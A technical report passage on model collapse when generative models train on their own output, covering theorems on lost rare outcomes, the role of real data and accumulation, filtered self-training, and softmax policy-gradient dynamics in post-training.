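This method can abandon an overgeneral rule even if no example has contradicted it. If "all strings" is first on the list and "even length" second, the learner may produce an odd-length string at the first step. At the second step it moves to even-length strings if the examples so far allow it, and it goes back only if an odd-length example appears. In larger collections, the learner may keep moving to narrower parts of the true language and so produce less varied strings.

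Kalavasis and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. They ask for a generator whose possible outputs eventually match the unseen part of the true language exactly. For collections that fail Angluin's test, no generator that writes text piece by piece, as language models do, can achieve this. One can work out whether such a generator can produce a given string, so if its range matched the true language, each string it couldn't produce would serve as a negative example. A learner could then use these examples to identify the language, which is impossible for these collections. Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of strings doesn't help if it must also settle on a final set of outputs. Models that train on their own output also lose variety, but here the loss occurs even with an endless supply of genuine examples.

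With real negative examples, a learner can achieve both valid output and full variety for any collection of candidates that can be put in a numbered list. Every wrong candidate either lacks a correct string or includes an incorrect one, so some labelled example will eventually contradict it. The learner can therefore try the candidates in any order, keeping each one until an example contradicts it. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that the feedback language models receive after their initial training could provide the negative examples. However, the theorem requires examples that eventually expose every error, and human or automatic feedback covers only a small share of what a model might write.

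### When waiting for contradiction is enough

In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study a version of the problem in which the learner may be slightly wrong. It sees only random positive examples and must choose a rule from a fixed class, but its errors on negative cases also count. It must be able to reach any desired accuracy with a number of examples that doesn't depend on which rule is true. They call a learner stable if it keeps its rule as long as new examples fit that rule.

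A stable learner can succeed only if the class of rules meets two conditions. First, the class must have a finite VC dimension, a standard limit on how flexible it is. Second, for any set of positive examples, the class must contain a narrowest rule that fits them, meaning one that accepts only the cases that every other fitting rule also accepts. These conditions are also sufficient, because the learner can choose that narrowest rule every time.

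A simple class of rules shows what goes wrong otherwise. It contains {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} with i at least 3. Once the learner has seen both 1 and 2, the true rule must have a third member, but that member may be too rare ever to appear. The safe answer, {1, 2}, isn't in the class. If the learner picks {1, 2, 3} and the truth is {1, 2, 4}, positive examples may never expose the mistake, even if half the cases it later has to judge are 3s.

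A learner that isn't stable can succeed by choosing i at random. If it chooses from 1,000 values, it accepts any particular wrong number with probability at most 1 in 1,000, so the expected share of cases that it wrongly accepts is at most 0.1 per cent. To do better, it must draw again from a longer list, which means giving up a rule that no example has contradicted. Ben-David and colleagues show that some other classes are learnable only with such random choices. A learner that waits for contradiction can recover only if it tries its rules in the right order, starting with the narrowest one that fits. If the class has no such rule, the learner can't recover however many correct examples it sees.

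## Why models trained only on their own output lose what they do not sample

Unlike the learners in the last section, which had an endless supply of genuine examples, a model that learns only from its own output has no such supply. The frequency-copying loop from the start of the report is simple enough that mathematicians can calculate how fast such a model loses words and prove that it eventually produces the same outcome forever.

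### Copying frequencies from a sample

In a simple example, a language has one common word that makes up 50 per cent of all text and fifty rare words that make up 1 per cent each. The first model has these probabilities and writes 100 words, each drawn at random. The second model uses the word frequencies in that text as its own probabilities and writes 100 words for a third model. This process continues, with each new model learning only from the 100 words written by the previous one.

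Each rare word has a 1 per cent chance of being chosen in any one draw, so the probability that it never appears in 100 draws is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it doesn't appear, its frequency falls to zero, and neither the second model nor any later one can produce it. A word that appears twice in the sample has a 13 per cent chance of disappearing in the next generation, while a word that appears five times has a 0.6 per cent chance. On average, about 18 of the fifty rare words disappear in the first generation, and about eight remain after ten generations.

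Each generation also has some chance, usually tiny, of drawing the same word all 100 times. Every later sample then consists of that word alone, so each single-word state is absorbing. Because the model can reach one of these states from any other state, it is certain to end up in one.

A word's chance of being the only one left at the end equals its starting frequency. Its expected frequency in the next sample equals its current frequency, so its average over many runs never changes. Every run ends with the word's frequency at either one or zero, so that average is also the share of runs in which it is the only word left. This share is half for the common word and 1 per cent for each rare word, so half of all runs end with only a word that was once rare.

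Overall variety declines much more slowly than the number of distinct words. We can measure variety as the chance that two words drawn from the same model differ, which starts at 0.745 in the example. Drawing two words from the next model is like picking two items from the sample of n words, putting the first back before picking the second. Both picks land on the same item with probability 1/n, in which case the words match. Otherwise, they are separate draws from the previous model and differ as often as before. Average variety is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation.

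With n = 100, the variety halves every 69 generations. After ten generations it is still about 0.67, 90 per cent of its starting value, but more than four fifths of the rare words have gone. A developer who tracked only variety would miss most of the damage.

Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare outcomes "early model collapse". In late collapse, the model converges to a distribution that barely resembles the original and often has far less variety.

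### How many generations it takes

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, apply the same chain to language models. Their model stores a separate set of next-word probabilities for each context, meaning the words that come before. When training runs to its limit, these probabilities equal the frequencies in the training data. The authors prove that total collapse, in which one word has all the probability, is certain for any given context. If H is the starting variety and s the number of possible words, the expected number of generations lies between

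1 + (n − 1)H/(1 − 1/s) and 1 + n(n − 1)H.

The time to collapse is at least of order n and at most of order n². In the example above, the limits are 76 and about 7,400 generations. Simulations by Seddik and colleagues suggest that the time is close to order n. Another part of their theorem supports this by showing that the chance that the model has not collapsed by generation m is at most nH(1 − 1/n)^m. Summing this bound over all generations, with each term capped at one, lowers the upper limit in the example from 7,400 generations to about 530.

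For a language model, n is the number of samples that follow one particular context. Even a huge collection of text contains few examples of most long contexts, so Seddik and colleagues expect total collapse in a given context to come fairly quickly. This is a reason for caution about Schaeffer and colleagues' estimate of trillions of generations for web-scale data. But a real network shares what it learns between similar contexts, which a separate table for each context can't do. Neither calculation gives a forecast for real models.

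Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that a word with λ occurrences in the original sample is still present after k generations with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). A word that occurs 100 times is almost certain to last ten generations and has at least a 63 per cent chance of lasting 100. The number of generations a word lasts is therefore roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original sample.

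They also simulated the loop on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using n-gram models, which predict each word from counts of short word sequences. Each generation had a million words or word pieces. The formula covers only single words, but it also closely matched the number of distinct sequences that survived in models using longer sequences.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting takes a long time, whereas Seddik and colleagues call total collapse relatively fast. The two results are compatible because they describe the same chain, in which rare words disappear within a few generations and common words last for roughly as many generations as the number of times they occur.

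Keeping some older output in the training set delays the permanent loss of variety but does not prevent it. Seddik and colleagues simulated loops in which each model trained on the output of the last few models instead of only the last one. A model that had collapsed to one word could then regain some variety, as long as the training set still contained older, more varied text. Once that text had dropped out, the model could no longer recover the variety.

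All these results assume that the sample stays the same size. If it instead doubles every generation, starting from 100, the shrinking factors are 0.99, 0.995, 0.9975 and so on, and their product never falls below about 0.98. On average, the loop loses only about 2 per cent of its variety, however long it runs, even with no outside data. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) prove a similar result for a broad class of models in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*. The sample size must grow faster than in proportion to the number of generations, and faster still if the estimation method has a substantial bias. However, doubling soon requires very large samples, since twenty doublings turn 100 into about 100 million, and it doesn't bring back the words lost in the first few generations.

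### What changes with continuous data

Images and measurements aren't made of separate words, so theorists often represent them with a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. In a similar loop, the model estimates the mean and variance from n numbers, draws n new numbers from the bell curve with those values, and repeats.

The variance tends to zero in every such loop, even when each estimate of it is right on average. In each generation, chance multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one. These factors compound, and a rise and a fall of equal percentage don't cancel. For example, a 50 per cent rise followed by a 50 per cent fall leaves 75 per cent of the original. With n = 100, a typical run loses nine tenths of its spread (the square root of the variance) in about 460 generations. Suresh and colleagues prove a more cautious bound, which gives at least a 95 per cent probability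 of a loss that large after about 2,100 generations. As with words, the time grows in proportion to n.

Narrowing is less final than losing words, however. In exact arithmetic the spread approaches zero but never reaches it, so the model never enters an absorbing state. A narrowed curve can also widen again by chance, whereas a lost word can't return. Because the mean wanders, the model can end up concentrated on values that the original data never contained, while a model that copies word frequencies can only repeat words it already had.

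A few very rare runs in which the variance explodes make averages over many runs misleading. Xu and colleagues calculate that, when the mean is known and fixed, the average squared error in the variance after T generations is (1 + 2/n)^T − 1 times the square of the true variance. With n = 100 and T = 1,000, that factor is about 400 million, even though the variance in a typical run has shrunk to about one twenty-thousandth of its original value. In Shumailov and colleagues' theorem on Gaussian models, the average distance from the original distribution likewise grows without limit while the variance goes to zero.

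### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint, before their 2024 article in *Nature*. For the language model experiments in *Nature*, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikitext-2. This lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. They then gave the model passages of 64 tokens (words or word pieces) and had it write the next 64. They trained the next generation on these continuations.

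The paper reports that models trained without any original text lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points or that it rose from 20 to 28, though neither of those levels matches the starting figure of 34. On either reading, the later models still predicted the original text far better than the model had before fine-tuning.

Given a passage about the builders of medieval churches, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Over the generations, the models produced more of the text that was likely under the first model, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. Losing rare words can't explain the unlikely text. Shumailov and colleagues list two sources of error besides finite samples. A model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure may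 fail to find the best fit. Either can add mistakes that the next generation learns.

Generating the text with beam search probably sped up the loss as well. Beam search compares several possible continuations and keeps the most probable, so it systematically removes unlikely text, while the frequency-copying model loses unlikely text only when it happens not to sample it.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of selection directly with image models. They trained one series of models on photographs of faces and another on handwritten digits. Each model started from scratch and, after the first generation, learned only from images made by earlier models. The researchers sampled images without any preference in some series, and in others used settings that favour typical, good-looking images, as developers often do.

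Without a preference for typical images, both quality and variety fell. Cross-hatched marks on the faces grew stronger each generation and were obvious by the fifth. The digits were illegible by the tenth. With a strong preference for typical images, the digits stayed legible, but the model eventually wrote each digit in roughly one way. A measure of how much of the real data's variety the model covers fell to zero.

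In their Gaussian version, Alemohammad and colleagues represent selection by multiplying the variance by a fixed factor before each sample. If the factor is 0.7, the average variance falls to about 3 per cent of its starting value in ten generations, no matter how large the sample is. Suresh and colleagues' finding that more data delays the loss therefore applies only when each model samples faithfully from what it has learned. Alemohammad and colleagues also found that keeping a fixed set of real images slowed the decline, while enough fresh real images could prevent it.

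### A 2026 test on code

The early experiments used small models and ordinary text or images. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, ran the loop on four programming models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 5,000 of those programs. They then measured how often a single attempt passed all the tests on two standard sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The table shows the results without filtering the programs.

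| Model | HumanEval+, start | After five rounds | MBPP+, start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 29.4% | 1.9% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 49.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 58.2% | 8.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 38.8% | 21.4% |

Filtering the programs first, with either outside checks or the model's own scores, changed the size of the decline, but no filter kept a model at its starting level.

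These are large losses for five rounds, and the resampling chain doesn't predict them. In the chain, the average share of every outcome stays constant, so the average share of correct programs would too. Over a large set of problems, pass@1 would hold roughly steady, while pass@k at large k would fall as rarer solutions disappeared. Here pass@1 fell by more than half on HumanEval+ in all four models, so at least part of the damage must come from something other than resampling, such as errors that each round of fine-tuning adds. The experiment is good evidence that a nearly closed loop can quickly and severely damage a code model, but weaker evidence that the damage is permanent. In the theorem, damage is permanent because outcomes are lost, and a low pass@1 doesn't show that the model can no longer produce correct programs.

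Some learners in a closed loop do not get worse. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* analyses simplified, linear networks that learn from data generated by their predecessors, and predicts that they can settle on a stable, well-structured dataset. The analysis does not cover nonlinear networks, so it is limited evidence about language models, but it shows that the end state depends on how a learner generalises as well as on what its samples leave out.

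### Is recovery "nearly impossible"?

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that once a model has collapsed in such a loop, "recovery is nearly impossible", but they cite no source for this. In the preceding sentence, they write that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible, citing only Shumailov and colleagues' 2023 preprint. They describe no experiment in which training a collapsed model on good data failed to restore it.

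Their own advice also suggests the opposite. When the warning signs become serious, they recommend reducing the share of synthetic data, making the model's output more varied, adding human data and returning to the last stable saved copy of the model. Returning to a saved copy replaces the collapsed model instead of repairing it, but for a developer the effect is much the same. Elsewhere in the review, they make a narrower claim that is much easier to defend, which is that certain image models "do not recover on their own" without enough real data.

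The exact theorem supports only the narrower claim, and only under two conditions. First, no outside data can enter the loop. In the opening example, a single real sentence containing a lost word would raise that word's frequency above zero again. Second, the model must be able to assign a probability of exactly zero. Seddik and colleagues use a softmax, which can do this only if some of its parameters become infinitely large. Their theory allows this by letting training run to its limit, but real training stops long before then. Shumailov and colleagues similarly require that the model be able to put all its probability on one outcome. If either condition fails, the theorem no longer rules out recovery, and only experiments can show how hard recovery is.

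## Why real data and outside selection can keep the loop open

Adding some real data to the example of the 100-word samples lets lost words return. Suppose each new word has a 10 per cent chance of coming from the original language and otherwise comes from the previous model. A lost word with a true frequency of 1 per cent then has a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in any one draw. Over 100 draws, its chance of returning is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent per generation, so it returns after ten or eleven generations on average. A model that has only the common word left has a 99.4 per cent chance of picking up another word in the next generation. The process no longer has any absorbing states, and its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on whether it started from a healthy model or a collapsed one.

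Average variety settles at about 0.71, close to the original 0.745, but about two thirds of the fifty rare words are still missing at any moment. A model trained on 100 real words would lack only 37 per cent of the rare words.

Fresh data is one way to bring in outside information. Another is to let something outside the model choose which of its outputs the next model learns from.

### Keeping old data instead of replacing it

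In the example so far, each sample replaces the one before. A developer could instead keep every sample and train each model on the whole pool. Suppose the first 100 words are real, each later generation adds 100 words written by the current model, and no more real data arrives.

A word in the first sample can now never disappear, because its occurrences stay in the pool. Its share can still drift, as in the Pólya urn, but each new batch moves it less than the last. The i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the pool, so it multiplies average variety by 1 − 1/(100i²) instead of 1 − 1/100. The product of all these factors is about 0.984, so the loop loses less than 2 per cent of its variety on average, however long it runs. But rare words missing from the first sample can return only through fresh data.

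*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two practices by training language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. The next model was trained from scratch, either on that collection alone or on all the collections so far, including the original.

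In every model the researchers tried, error on held-out original stories rose with each generation when synthetic text replaced the earlier training data, but stayed level or fell when the synthetic text was added to it. The accumulating models also trained on more text, so the researchers ran a control in which the data grew at the same rate but was entirely synthetic. Those models still got worse, though more slowly than with replacement, so keeping the original text helped in a way that extra synthetic text did not.

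Gerstgrasser and colleagues found less uniform results for other kinds of model. In a model that generates the shapes of drug molecules, the error stayed roughly constant over eight rounds of accumulation. In a model of faces, the error kept rising, although much more slowly than with replacement, and the generated faces eventually lost details such as glasses. They also cite an earlier experiment, with a different model and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation.

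They explain the difference with linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and then produces noisy labels for the next model. If each round's data replaces the previous data, every round adds the same amount to the average squared error. If the data accumulates, the noise from round i affects only 1/i of it, so it adds 1/i² as much. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below π²/6, or about 1.64. If the synthetic data accumulates but the original data is thrown away, round i adds 1/i as much, and that sum grows without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

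| Training data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All data so far, including the original | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Full accumulation takes a lot of compute, because the tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first. Training each model on a fixed-size random subset of the pool takes less. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error seems to level off in this case too, but that nobody had proved it when they wrote.

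Models can also degrade in other ways while their average error stays stable. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained successive image models on their predecessors' output, starting from up to 32,768 small photographs. Early models produced new images, but after several rounds the models could only copy their training images. In the main experiments, each round's output replaced the earlier data, but they report the same shift when new data was added to the old. Choosing a more varied training subset from the pool of available images slowed the shift.

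### The same results under different definitions

The dispute over whether accumulation prevents collapse is partly about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues describe two groups that interpreted the same graph in opposite ways. Alemohammad and colleagues trained face models on a fixed set of photographs plus growing amounts of synthetic data. The models' FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted any increase as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only error that grows without limit, and cited the same curve as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

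Schaeffer and colleagues find a similar problem in the 2023 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues. They read its language-model graph as showing perplexity rising at first, then falling back and settling 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. This isn't collapse under three of their eight definitions, including unlimited growth in error and loss of rare material. It is collapse under another, because later models produced text that the original model never would have.

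Xu and colleagues object to definitions based on average error over many runs, since a developer trains only one series of models. They define collapse by the probability that a single series ends up at least a certain distance from the truth, however large its samples.

Schaeffer and colleagues also set out what they consider realistic conditions for pretraining: more computing power, more and better data, synthetic text that accumulates alongside real text, and a falling share of real text. Giving more weight to studies that match these conditions, they forecast that average error will stay contained and some rare material will be lost, but they can't say how much or how fast. The weighting favours accumulation experiments such as those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. Schaeffer and Koyejo worked on both papers. But Schaeffer and colleagues' assumption that developers keep old data is hard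 to dispute for pretraining, and they acknowledge that the accumulation results concern average error and don't settle what happens to rare material.

### A theorem for a shrinking real share, and its exceptions

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove a general version of the accumulation result. They start with n real samples. In each round, the current model generates n synthetic samples, which they add to the pool, and they fit the next model to the whole pool by maximum likelihood. After 100 rounds, about 1 per cent of the pool is real.

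They show that, with high probability, the model's parameters stay within a distance of the truth proportional to 1/√n, however many rounds there are. The sample size per round has to grow with the number of rounds, but very slowly. Going from a thousand rounds to a million requires at most sixteen times as many samples.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The true distribution belongs to the family of models the learner can represent.
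- Every model in the family gives a positive probability to the same set of outcomes.
- Small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the probabilities.
- The data can distinguish nearby parameter settings from one another.

Barzilai and Shamir argue that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. A softmax meets the second condition. The last is more doubtful for large networks, where many different parameter settings can produce the same output.

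Without smoothness, a model can collapse quickly even if all the original data stays in the pool. In one construction, the real data is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model family also includes models that put a little probability between 2 and 3, partly in a spike that gets narrower as that probability increases.

The first fitted model is excellent, but it puts about 1/(4n) of its probability between 2 and 3, so n samples from it have roughly a one in five chance of including a value in that range. The second model can then place a very narrow spike on that stray value, making it extremely probable. The gain outweighs the slightly worse fit to all the other data, so the second model moves far from the truth. More data doesn't help, because for any n there is a family that fails this way. In another construction, a single family fails for every sample size, after a number of rounds that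 can grow as slowly as log log n.

The authors call these examples artificial and doubt that one could exist without such abrupt changes. The examples still disprove the claim that keeping the original data always prevents collapse. Real data prevents collapse only if the learner can't gain much by fitting a few synthetic errors while fitting everything else less well.

### How fast real data can correct the model

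Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give an exact condition for when a model that fits a bell curve to accumulating data converges to the truth. The model has no way to distinguish real samples from synthetic ones, so it treats them all alike. The condition depends on the real share of each round's new batch multiplied by that batch's share of the whole pool. The model converges if and only if the sum of these products over all rounds is infinite. A similar sum determined whether the reward-only learner would keep returning to the better action.

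If every batch has the same size, batch t makes up about 1/t of the pool. A constant real share of 1 per cent is enough for the model to converge, because 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) is infinite. The real share can also shrink to zero, but only slowly. If it falls like 1/√t, the sum is finite and some error remains forever. If it falls like 1/ln t, the model converges, but the real share is still about 7 per cent after a million rounds.

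With no new real data, the average squared error in the mean never exceeds twice its initial value, but it doesn't go to zero. Gerstgrasser and colleagues would say such a model has avoided collapse, yet it fails Turgeman and Tirer's test.

Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error shrinks at the same rate as with purely real data, so halving the squared error in the mean takes about twice as much data. With 90 per cent synthetic data, as in the example at the start of this section, it takes 32 times as much, and with 99 per cent, about 10¹⁵ times as much. In simulations that began with 20 real samples, the error also rose before it fell. The increase was 25 per cent with 90 per cent synthetic data and 62 per cent with 99 per cent.

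These figures show the value of recognising synthetic data. In a pool of a million samples, 90 to 95 per cent of them synthetic, the real samples alone would give an estimate as good as one from about a thousand times as much usable data. Turgeman and Tirer also repeatedly trained an image model on a mix of photographs and synthetic images. As long as each batch included some real photographs, every later model was better than the first. But when the synthetic share was high, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict. They suggest their simple model and training method may be the reason.

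Some developers can't keep their old data, for instance because of privacy rules. In *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, He, Xu and Cheng (2025) study a learner that combines a fresh real batch with synthetic data from the previous model each round, then discards both. The learner can tell real data from synthetic and weight them differently. With 100 synthetic samples per round, the real batch needs a weight above about 1 per cent, or the average error in the variance grows without limit.

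Above that level, synthetic data can improve the estimate, because the previous model carries information from real batches that no longer exist. When the two batches are equally large, the best weight for the real data is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The squared error in the mean is then 62 per cent of the error from using the latest real batch alone. When only a tenth of the data is real, their formula puts this figure at 53 per cent for simple mixing and 28 per cent for the best weighting. With a constant weight, some error always remains, because the learner can't accumulate all the data it has received.

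### When models learn from one another

A model can also avoid collapse without receiving real data directly. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent a group of models as a network, with an arrow from each model to those that learn from its output. A source that never changes, such as a stock of human text or a frozen model, counts as stable. A student that learns only from a frozen teacher doesn't collapse, even though all its data is synthetic, because the teacher's errors don't grow from round to round.

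A model that learns only from itself collapses, and it can make models that learn from it collapse too. In one example, a model learns from both a stable source and a model trained only on itself, and it collapses because the data from the self-trained model keeps getting worse. A constant supply of good data does not prevent collapse if the errors in the rest of the data grow without limit.

In Wei, Zhang and Zhang's *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026), every model keeps its own real data, and the network is stable near an equilibrium if each model gives synthetic data a small enough weight. When the links between models are strong, the paper's theorem guarantees stability only for smaller weights, because an error in one model can spread to the others and come back amplified. These links also make the models more alike when their real data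 differs.

### Filtering a model's own output

Selection works without any new examples to imitate. In filtered self-training, a developer repeats three steps:

1. The model produces several answers to each problem.
2. An outside check, such as a suite of tests, accepts some answers and rejects the others.
3. The developer trains the model on the accepted answers.

The developer drops the rejected answers, so the model trains only on positive examples. Outside information enters through the choice of which answers to keep. Each decision supplies at most one bit, far less than a worked solution written by a person, but a closed loop receives no outside information.

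The check doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, and each new model exactly copies the mix of accepted answers. The odds of a correct answer then triple every round, so a model that starts at 20 per cent correct reaches 43, 69 and 87 per cent over three rounds. If the check accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the share of correct answers would, on average, stay the same.

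Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* that this kind of selection can prevent collapse, and analyse the conditions under which it works. One of their tests used Llama-2, a language model from Meta, to summarise news. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, describe the filter as a score for how closely a generated text matches a genuine one. The real data therefore determined which synthetic texts the model learned from.

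Better selection does not prevent every kind of damage. When Song and colleagues retrained code models on the models' own programs, the models got worse even when outside checks had filtered the programs first. Filtering out faulty programs doesn't prevent errors that the fine-tuning itself introduces.

A pass-or-fail check also doesn't preserve variety among correct answers, because it opens the loop only with respect to correctness. If a problem has two valid methods, the check accepts both. Their relative shares then drift by chance, as the word frequencies did, and nothing outside the loop influences which method survives.

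### When the selector is wrong or has a favourite

The calculation with the 90 and 30 per cent acceptance rates assumed that the check's mistakes were random, but real checks often make the same mistake every time. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's programs are correct, 30 per cent have a fault that the tests never expose, and the tests catch the remaining 60 per cent. If the model then learns to copy the accepted programs perfectly, 25 per cent of its programs will be correct after one round, but 75 per cent will have the hidden fault, which becomes its normal behaviour. Further rounds change nothing on average, because the tests accept both kinds every time.

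Selection by preference can narrow the range of a model's outputs even when nothing is wrong with the rejected ones. Suppose a model produces two styles of picture equally often, and people shown one of each choose style A 60 per cent of the time. The model generates pictures in pairs, a person picks one from each pair, and the next model learns from the chosen pictures. If x is style A's current share, the next model's share is x² + 1.2x(1 − x). The share rises from 50 to 55 per cent in the first round and passes 95 per cent in the fourteenth. Style B eventually vanishes, even though people chose it in 40 per cent of direct comparisons with style A.

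Ferbach and co-authors studied this kind of curation in a 2024 paper whose title states that such models "provably optimize human preferences". Qiao and colleagues cite it as showing that preference-based curation can make variance vanish. Real data limits the effect. If a tenth of the training pictures in the example are unselected real ones, split evenly between the two styles, style A settles at about 79 per cent.

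Qiao and colleagues study a selector with incomplete knowledge, such as a hospital or bank that can compare synthetic data only with its own records, which cover a small and unrepresentative part of the population. In their mathematical model, each round adds data to a pool that keeps the original real sample. Without selection and with 100 samples per round, the average variance would settle at about 98 per cent of its initial value. But if the selector always keeps the samples closest to one target, the variance goes to zero and the mean moves to the target. The variance falls as a power law, quickly at first and then very slowly. Keeping the original data doesn't prevent this, because its share of the pool shrinks while every new batch has the same bias.

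Their experiments with image models partly support the theorem. They divided the real images unevenly among ten parties, who used them only as references for selection. In each round the model generated four times as many images as the selector kept. The table shows the FID after ten rounds, where lower is better.

| Selection method | CIFAR-10 (objects) | STL-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
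| Random choice | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Closest to the centre of the local reference | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Matching the spread of the local reference | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Reference combined from all parties (better of two versions) | 71 | 65 | 69 |

Selecting with a local reference was worse than choosing at random on both object datasets, but better on faces. A separate measure of variety fell below the random baseline only on CIFAR-10, so a biased selector didn't always reduce variety over ten rounds. The combined reference, which the parties built without sharing raw images, gave the best FID on all three datasets.

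Even a perfect selector can only accept correct answers that the model still produces. If a correct answer has a probability of one in a thousand and the model makes 100 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is about 9.5 per cent, the same as the chance of the lost word returning at the start of this section. If the probability is one in a million, that chance falls to about 0.01 per cent. The lost word's chance would stay at about 9.5 per cent even if the model's probability of producing it were zero, because the real data supplies it.

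## Whether a lost response has probability zero or only a very small one

In the last section's example, real data could restore a word that the model had stopped producing. Reward training supplies no such examples, so a lost response returns only if the model happens to produce it again or if training on something else raises its probability. A softmax policy with finite scores never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so it has no strictly absorbing state. It can still have nearly absorbing states, depending on how strongly training raises the probability of a rare response.

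### The push on a rare response

Suppose the model keeps one score θⱼ for each response j to a question. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

πⱼ = e^θⱼ ÷ Σᵢ e^θᵢ.

If θⱼ rises by a small amount δ, πⱼ rises by δπⱼ(1 − πⱼ), and every other πᵢ falls by δπᵢπⱼ. Write rᵢ for the reward of response i and J for the average reward, Σ πᵢrᵢ. The average reward then changes by

δπⱼ(1 − πⱼ)rⱼ − δΣ πᵢπⱼrᵢ (summed over the other responses) = δπⱼ(rⱼ − J).

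Dividing by δ gives the gradient, πⱼ(rⱼ − J), which is the response's probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the same product for tasks with several steps, with an extra factor for how often the learner reaches each situation. Training changes each score in proportion to its gradient, so for the same advantage over the average, a less probable response gets a smaller increase in its score.

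The best response can fall further behind a more common one even when it starts out fairly common itself. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 1/6, the second-best has reward 0.95 and probability 1/3, and responses with reward 0 share the remaining half. The average reward is about 0.483. The best response's score then rises at a rate of 1/6 × 0.517, or 0.086, while the second-best's rises at 1/3 × 0.467, or 0.156. The second-best response pulls further ahead because it is twice as common, even as the average reward improves.

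This requires the worthless responses. With only the two good responses, the average reward would lie between their rewards, so the better one's score would rise and the other's would fall.

### How far the best response can fall

In this example, the second-best response keeps gaining probability relative to the best one until the worthless responses together are only about a tenth as likely as the best response. The best response's probability at that point depends on the number of worthless responses. If there is only one, its score drops quickly, and the best response never falls below about a quarter of the second-best's probability. If there are 60, each is so unlikely that its score hardly moves. Nearly all the change then comes from the two useful scores, and the larger one grows faster. For very small training steps, the equations give a minimum probability for the best response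 of about one in three million with 60 worthless responses, and about one in 180 million with an unlimited number.

The size of the reward gap matters just as much. If the second-best response earned 0.8 instead of 0.95, the best response's probability would fall only from 50 to 39 per cent of the second-best's, however many worthless responses there were.

The best response eventually recovers, but very slowly. Once the worthless responses have gone, the average reward is about 0.95, and only the best response has a reward well above that. Its score rises at a rate of only about 0.05 times its own probability, so recovery from a probability of one in 180 million takes billions of steps at a learning rate of 1.

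*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, with exact gradients, after some finite time the best action's probability only rises, so its lowest value over the run is above zero. That time can be very long. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) shows that, in a task with a chain of decisions, the best action's score falls throughout a long first phase.

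### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that a long delay can occur with a single decision and a good starting model. They study REINFORCE, the basic method behind GRPO, in the following setting:

- The best response earns 1 and the second-best 1 − 3ε, where ε is at most 1/64. (The 0.95 used above is just outside this range.)
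- About 1/ε other responses earn nothing.
- The starting probabilities are 1/6 for the best response, 1/3 for the second-best and a half for the rest.
- The learner uses exact gradients, with a learning rate α of at most 1/5, and with or without a KL penalty towards the starting model.

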